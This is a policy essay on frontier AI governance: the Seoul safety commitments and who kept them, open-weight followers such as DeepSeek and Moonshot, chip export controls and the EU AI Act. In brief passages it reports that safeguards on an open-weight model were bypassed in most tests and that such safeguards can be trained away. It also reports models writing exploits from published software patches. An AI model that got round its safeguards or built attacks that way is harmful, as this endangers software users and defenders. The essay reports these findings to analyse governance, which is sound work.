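Under the commitments, a company decides in advance which risks it would find intolerable and sets thresholds for them. A threshold might be the point at which a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The company then assesses its models, including before release, and explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or protecting its weights from theft. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Taken literally, this could require a developer to abandon its most valuable product because of its own test results.

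Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, the document that sets out its thresholds and safeguards, before the Paris summit in February 2025. This was the only promise with a date, and the easiest for outsiders to check.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives companies considerable leeway. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would cause harm disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the frontier could argue that none of its models qualify. No one is officially responsible for checking compliance.

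The text also gives a larger role to home governments than to the summit's hosts, Britain and South Korea. Companies should seek advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and share with them details too sensitive to publish. The United States was the home government of nine of the first 16 signatories. Britain and South Korea had arranged the promises but kept no special right to see how the companies carried them out.

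### Who published a framework

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, announced that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises (press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). Some of these companies had at least published something, including xAI, which had a draft that it replaced with a final version later that year.

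In March METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had announced more than half of them since the start of the year. The deadline therefore seems to have prompted companies to publish that might otherwise have waited. But it had no lasting effect on companies that had not yet published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December, lists the same twelve companies.

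The table below combines that edition with a second list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, to show what each of the 20 signatories had published by December 2025.

| Published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework with risk thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework that lacks at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
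| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Every signatory had promised thresholds and a rule for stopping, the core of the pledge, but by this count only six of the 20 had put them in writing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung among the companies that broke their promise, for a total of eight. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

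The six companies with the most complete frameworks include all three leading American developers, so the commitments worked reasonably well as a way to make frontier companies explain themselves. They worked much less well as a limit on what anyone may build, because DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important companies just behind the frontier, never signed.

Host governments' influence over their own companies made less difference than one might expect. Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed the deadline tied to the Paris summit. Of the two South Korean signatories, Naver published its framework early, in 2024 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices.

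### How precise the limits are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

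This is a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear engineers had decades of accidents to learn from. It may be fairer to compare the companies with one another. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so inexperience does not explain all of the gaps. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company may be doing more or less than its framework requires.

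The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Both companies could then say they had kept their Seoul commitments while treating equally dangerous models differently.

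Anterola and colleagues propose to translate such wording into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from each success. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, so the expected harm is $20 million. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises by $40 million, to $60 million. The calculation also includes a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. A regulator could then apply a single limit to every company.

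Nobody currently has good enough numbers to do this reliably. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of their other values are illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Some of the vagueness in the companies' thresholds therefore reflects a real lack of evidence, but a company can state who has the power to stop a release without better data.

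### The retreat of 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The index, published in July, uses evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the seven had published a framework, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not, almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Its rating of Anthropic relied on the company's own word.

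The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did, a condition that is not in the Seoul text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action and that several of its seven reviewers share its worries. This is a reason to be careful with the grades, but anyone can confirm the changes in wording by comparing the old and new policies.

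Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced some of its own commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not commit to follow alone. It also dropped cyberattacks as a separate category. The previous version had included them but had not set a threshold.

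In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in software, including almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public at first, although its policy no longer required restraint in this area. That counts against the view that companies hold back only when a written rule requires it, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy.

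A company can weaken its safety policy without breaching the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to revise their approach if they explain why. The commitments therefore give little assurance to a developer that would accept a costly delay only if its rivals did the same, since those rivals could revise their policies instead.

### New Delhi and Dumfries House

The summits' focus had meanwhile shifted from existential risks at Bletchley Park to AI's practical impact at New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called the Paris summit, where the frameworks promised in Seoul were due, a "missed opportunity".

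On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers among the signatories. All five foreign companies had also signed at Seoul.

The companies agreed to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to improve their testing across languages and cultural settings. They can choose their own evaluation tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

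Neither promise requires a company to hold back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people used their chatbots in 2025, and any company that wants Indian customers has its own reasons to test in Hindi or Tamil. The language commitment was still an achievement for the people who had campaigned for it. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it clear but nonbinding and credit years of research and advocacy for it. The commitment may also help with safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

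The Dumfries House Principles are broader. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. After further confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, published the principles on 4 December. There are ten, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). Contributors came from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere.

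The Dumfries House Principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They also call for "prudence at the frontier", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). That phrase could mean anything from a short delay to a halt in development.

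It is unclear whether the companies have bound themselves to do anything. The foundation says the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system and are meant to help people judge their choices. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. A watchdog therefore could not compile a compliance table like the one for Seoul.

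The demands on companies weakened after Seoul, measured by what a company might have to give up. The purpose of each meeting explains this better than the choice of host country, since Britain co-hosted the meeting that produced the most demanding of the three pledges and its king sponsored the vaguest. The organisers at Seoul wanted to prevent disasters, India wanted evidence about jobs and models that work in its languages, and the King wanted principles that people from many sectors could support. Companies may also have become more cautious after Seoul because the specific promise they made there allowed watchdogs to name those that broke it. The later pledges did not replace the Seoul commitments, which still apply to the companies that signed them.

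### What a host can offer, and what it cannot threaten

Companies attend these meetings partly to meet ministers who may later write rules or sign contracts. George Osborne was one of the first people to welcome the Dumfries House Principles. He is a former British finance minister who now heads OpenAI for Countries, the part of OpenAI that works with governments. The director of the Ditchley Foundation said the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power".

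A company that signs a pledge also gains a reputation for responsibility before it has done anything. The Midas Project warned that companies could profit from safety promises they failed to keep. Companies have influence over a pledge's wording because the summit's host needs their consent. The Seoul text's exceptions for commercial secrets and changes of approach suited the companies well, whoever proposed them.

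Access to international meetings on AI may be worth less as a reward than it was in 2024, because another invitation gives corporate leaders little that they lack. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) observe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that these leaders already have a place in such meetings.

A host government has little to threaten the companies with. Britain can't stop a training run in California, and the Seoul commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba kept the right to sell their models after staying out of Seoul, whereas countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol or the Kimberley Process lost trade. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

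Britain, South Korea and India could have used more power than they did. Each is a market state, with some influence over foreign companies that want to sell there. Each could pass a law that made sales conditional on a published framework. But if a country with a medium-sized market did this alone, companies might release their best models elsewhere first. India has a much larger market, yet it asked mainly for things the companies had reasons to do anyway.

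Reputation influences some companies more than others. The rush to publish in early 2025 suggests that several companies cared about meeting a public deadline. Mistral seems to have cared less. Replying to Axios about the July 2026 index, it argued that the method penalises open-source developers, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is a risk in itself. Customers who choose Mistral because they agree with that view are unlikely to leave over the lack of a published framework.

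### From pledge to law

Critics object that the Seoul signatories define their own limits. Each company chooses its thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can change them afterwards. Anterola and colleagues warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom, because a company that adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold puts pressure on the others to match it.

Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that the pledges create standards lawmakers can later adopt. For example, California's SB 53, a light bill that Anthropic supported, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for this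 standard, since three companies had such policies before it. But once twelve companies had published frameworks, it was harder for any developer to argue that the requirement was impractical.

The law answers only part of the criticism. A large developer in California must now have a framework and follow it, but it still chooses its own thresholds. The fine may even encourage vagueness, because a promise to stop at a precise test score is easier to enforce than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on this point, because companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers. Mistral never published a framework after Seoul, but it has signed the code, which requires it to give one to regulators.

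## DeepSeek and the spread of open-weight models

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, did not sign the Seoul commitments. On 26 December 2024, seven months after the summit, it released V3, a general-purpose model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone could download either model. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gave V3 a composite test score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models open to the public, on tests of mathematics and programming. A week after R1's release, NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer expensive chips than they had thought.

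Much of the alarm came from V3's training cost. DeepSeek's technical report put the training at 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export limits. That comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered only the final training of V3, though many people took it for the price of catching up with OpenAI. It left out salaries, earlier research, the trial runs in which DeepSeek compared designs and data, and the further training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Buying the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 for about two months would have cost several times the reported figure.

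The $5.576 million is a fair guide to the cost of one more training run for a company that already has the staff, methods and chips, but a poor one to the cost of acquiring them. DeepSeek's success therefore did not mean that hundreds of firms could now do the same. It still cast doubt on the small-club premise, the assumption that binding a few companies is enough to govern a capability. In May 2024, the organisers at Seoul had gathered most of the companies that seemed to matter. Three weeks before the Paris summit, one of the most discussed models in the world was from DeepSeek, which had made no commitments.

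### Newcomers, followers and downloads

A company outside the club may reach the frontier on its own. Moonshot, a Beijing company that did not sign at Seoul either, came close in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and two above Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which tied for third place. A newcomer like this defeats a norm against building something, because it can build the thing even if every member keeps its promise. Members may also stop complying once they see a rival gain from staying out, as in the earlier invented example, where two outsiders raised the smallest workable coalition from four companies to six.

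More often the outsider is a follower that catches up some months later. The members can still act together, but the effect is temporary. If they all refuse to release a model with some dangerous ability, the public goes without it only until the follower releases its own. Norms about the order of events hold up better. A promise to warn the owners of vulnerable software before releasing a model that can attack it requires only that the members develop such a model before the follower does.

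Developers cannot enforce norms about how people use a model once people can download its weights and run them on their own hardware. When customers use Claude or ChatGPT over the internet, every request passes through computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can refuse it, ban the customer or withdraw the model. It has no such control over downloaded weights. A company that has signed international commitments can still release a model this way. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed at Seoul, and in August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the nonprofit SaferAI had already found that another Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused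 none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight release. It can delete its own copy and stop offering the model, but other people keep theirs and can pass them on. It also cannot fix a weak safeguard for someone who prefers the old version. The safeguards built into the weights come from training, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), warns that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse them. DuPont reduced the supply of CFCs when it stopped making them, but a developer that regrets a release has no comparable way to reduce the supply of its model, because copying a file costs almost nothing.

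There are still good reasons to release weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no provider can change or discontinue the model it depends on. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety research. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which limits who can run them. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

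### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
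|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the often quoted "three months" depends on when the gap was measured and could easily have been two or five.

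The gap in cybersecurity looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch AI index of hacking ability. It found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so timing explains some of the difference from Raschka's figure, but probably not all of it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with one from June on three simulated networks, and the result puts Moonshot's model about five months behind when its weights came out.

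AISI's earlier tests, published in July, suggest that open-weight models lag further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations.

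It is hard to find a steady trend since 2024 in how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Raschka's lags go up and down. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at three months in October 2025 and at four in its May 2026 update. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, and its December results suggest that it has roughly held since. A constant gap is not reassuring if the frontier moves quickly, because the models people can download this winter are still far more capable than those they could download last winter.

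Some evidence suggests that the followers are further behind than these numbers imply. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the nine with public questions, but eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes by accident because its questions turn up in the training data, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, whereas Raschka puts R1 further behind than Llama 3.1 had been, so estimates of how the gap has changed over time also depend on the choice of tests.

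All these comparisons also start from models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The public gap is enough for a norm about release, but a norm about what companies may train would have to use the gap from the best unreleased model, and nobody outside the companies can measure that.

Followers might fall further behind as training becomes more expensive. V3 had 671 billion parameters, while Z.ai has designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, and that 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States, against about 10 percent to China. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap depends more on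 economics than on ability, because revenue from AI pays for further investment in it. This is plausible, but people could have made a similar argument before V3, and Moonshot has narrowed the gap since.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers save money partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model gains some of the stronger one's skill without repeating all of its expensive training. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, trained several smaller models on them and gave those away too. R1's licence lets anyone do the same.

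OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. The American companies regard this practice as taking their research investment, and say it can produce models without their safeguards. Critics answer that the same companies trained on books and websites without the owners' consent. Both complaints have some merit, but the practical question for the small group of frontier companies is whether they can stop the practice.

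They have had some success. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5. But *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those two companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. Concentration helps less than it might here, because even if there are only four or five good models, a follower needs access to just one and can use whichever company has the weakest safeguards.

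Distillation does help the club in one way, because a developer that keeps a model private also slows the followers that would have trained on its answers. If the leaders paused for three months, a follower that relied heavily on distillation would soon run short of better answers to train on, while one that could do its own research would use the time to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score suggests that Moonshot can do much of its own research, though distillation from several models at once might account for some of the score.

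### Moving control to chips and cloud computing

If the set of model companies keeps changing, a government could try to control their suppliers instead, which are fewer and harder to replace. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) explains how American law reaches these suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and every advanced chip depends at some stage on American technology, such as design software. Washington therefore claims the right to stop the sale of a chip made in Taiwan even if no American company takes part. A foreign firm that disobeys may lose all business with American companies, so most comply.

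Until November 2026, Chinese developers could get round these rules by renting chips in other countries. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to prevent this, which took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or risk losing future exports.

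The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", as the rule calls it. An NVIDIA H100 counts for about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have totalled nearly three times the threshold. The rule treats data centres as one if they are linked to work together. A Chinese company might still spread its customers' requests over many small, separate sites, but a large training run needs closely connected chips. The rule should therefore affect training more than everyday use.

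Moonshot expects delays. According to The Business Times' sources, the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power entirely. If each new model again arrived 64 days behind and nobody else released a better open-weight one in between, the gap would grow from two months to about eight before the next release narrowed it, or to about fourteen with a year between releases. Other companies will release models too, so the real gap should stay smaller. Z.ai's flagship could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size. If so, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

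The rule also relies on exporters and data centres knowing who their customers are. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. The new rule adds licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion. Some Asian data centres have already started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

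The suppliers therefore give at least one government real leverage over the companies that follow. But restricting chips cannot single out harmful uses, because the same chips can run a model that designs medicines or one that attacks networks, and a shortage slows both. A shortage also has no effect on models that people have already downloaded, such as GLM-5.3, and it may even encourage open releases. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) recounts that Moonshot stopped taking subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. By publishing the weights, Moonshot let companies with more chips run the model. The American rule that tightened access to chips also formally abolished the 2025 control on exporting certain model weights.

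A chip rule is also a poor substitute for a norm, since the companies it slows have not accepted any standard of conduct and have a strong incentive to evade it. They also cannot predict how the rule will change. In January 2026 the United States began to review sales of some powerful chips to China, including NVIDIA's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Within a week a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales of the next generation of chips for two years. *Rationed Intelligence* objects that countries that are not US allies have no forum in which to contest such decisions. A developer in one of those countries might agree that dangerous models need limits and still see chip controls as a way to keep it behind.

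### What a few months are worth

A lead in AI can give defenders time to prepare for attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which can find flaws in software and write attacks that exploit them, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They judge that GLM-5.3, which came out in August, can also build complete attacks by itself. The restriction therefore gave defenders about four months to find vulnerabilities before attackers could use similar tools.

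Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. Tests that summer don't really support this. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and AISI found it comparable to models released before Mythos. But if Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, Uren's claim was only about two months early.

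Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, raises a different doubt, about whether the wait prevented much harm. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence of damage and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert mostly kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, though he thought it suited people who, like him, had already expected a difficult period. An increase in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, since defenders also produce disclosures when they find and fix flaws.

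A software flaw also stays dangerous after someone has found it, until the software's maker has written a repair, published it and got it onto users' machines. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out from them how to attack six recent versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Once followers have such a model, every published repair can help attackers until users install it.

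Four months is long enough to search the most important programs for flaws, but probably much too short for every hospital and water company to update its systems. If followers stay that close, a norm that asks developers to hold back a dangerous model will be only as useful as the precautions other people take before a comparable model can be downloaded. In this case those people are software makers and users, and there are far too many of them to bring into a negotiation.

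## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union (EU) has put its demands into law, so a company that wants to offer its models there cannot opt out by not signing, as DeepSeek did with the Seoul commitments. The AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The duties in that chapter took effect on 2 August 2025.

The EU is a market state in frontier AI. It has its own developers, such as Mistral, but none meets the frontier threshold in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), which requires a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the companies the EU needs to bind are therefore American or Chinese.

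### Which companies the Act covers

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. A company that gives its model away is also a provider, so the Act covers DeepSeek and Moonshot if they make their weights available in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests, as a rough test, that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

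All providers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose unusual capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold and change the threshold itself.

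The presumption would not have covered DeepSeek's V3. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission could have designated V3, but only after noticing and assessing it. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it favours companies that follow the leaders and train efficiently.

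The provider of a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties.

### The Code of Practice

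The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess or reduce a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to provide that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including the developers, according to Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency. It went through three drafts and missed its original May deadline.

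The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out specific steps for meeting the broad duties in Article 55. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes several of them. A signatory assesses risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and continues to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on how it has used the model and which techniques it expects to use over the next six months. It also has to consider whether the model could automate AI research. These commitments resemble the ones companies made at Seoul, except that a regulator now receives the reports.

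Governments as well as companies sought lighter rules. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models because they worried about competitiveness. The EU may have no frontier developer, but some member states have companies that hope to become one, so those states negotiated partly as home states.

The code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, because they can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency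 and copyright rules.

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, including the three that signed at Seoul. The Act still applies to Meta and to any Chinese company that offers its models in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

### What a refusal costs

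Companies may legally refuse to sign the code, and the disadvantages are fairly small, especially for a company with Meta's legal budget. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the AI Office by what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means", which could take more work and leave more room for dispute. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office planned to give signatories particular help during the first year. A signatory might also pay a smaller fine, since *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

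The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion, even if it made most of its sales outside Europe. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with sales of €50 million, that would be 30 percent of a year's revenue, so the maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for small developers. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

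Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request that a provider restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. This is a serious threat to a company that sells access over the internet, because the Commission can tell it to switch off its European service. It matters much less to a developer that has already published its model's weights. A fine may also be hard to collect if the developer has no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe.

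### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, demand the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can use. Britain's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, had to wait for developers to grant access. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so the company cannot watch the tests, and it can appoint outside experts after checking their links to the company over at least the previous year. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep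 a model off the market before opening proceedings.

A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The AI Office would rather avoid formal proceedings, and *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice.

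The office may also lack the staff for many investigations. Pisonero Hernández reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. In a study cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

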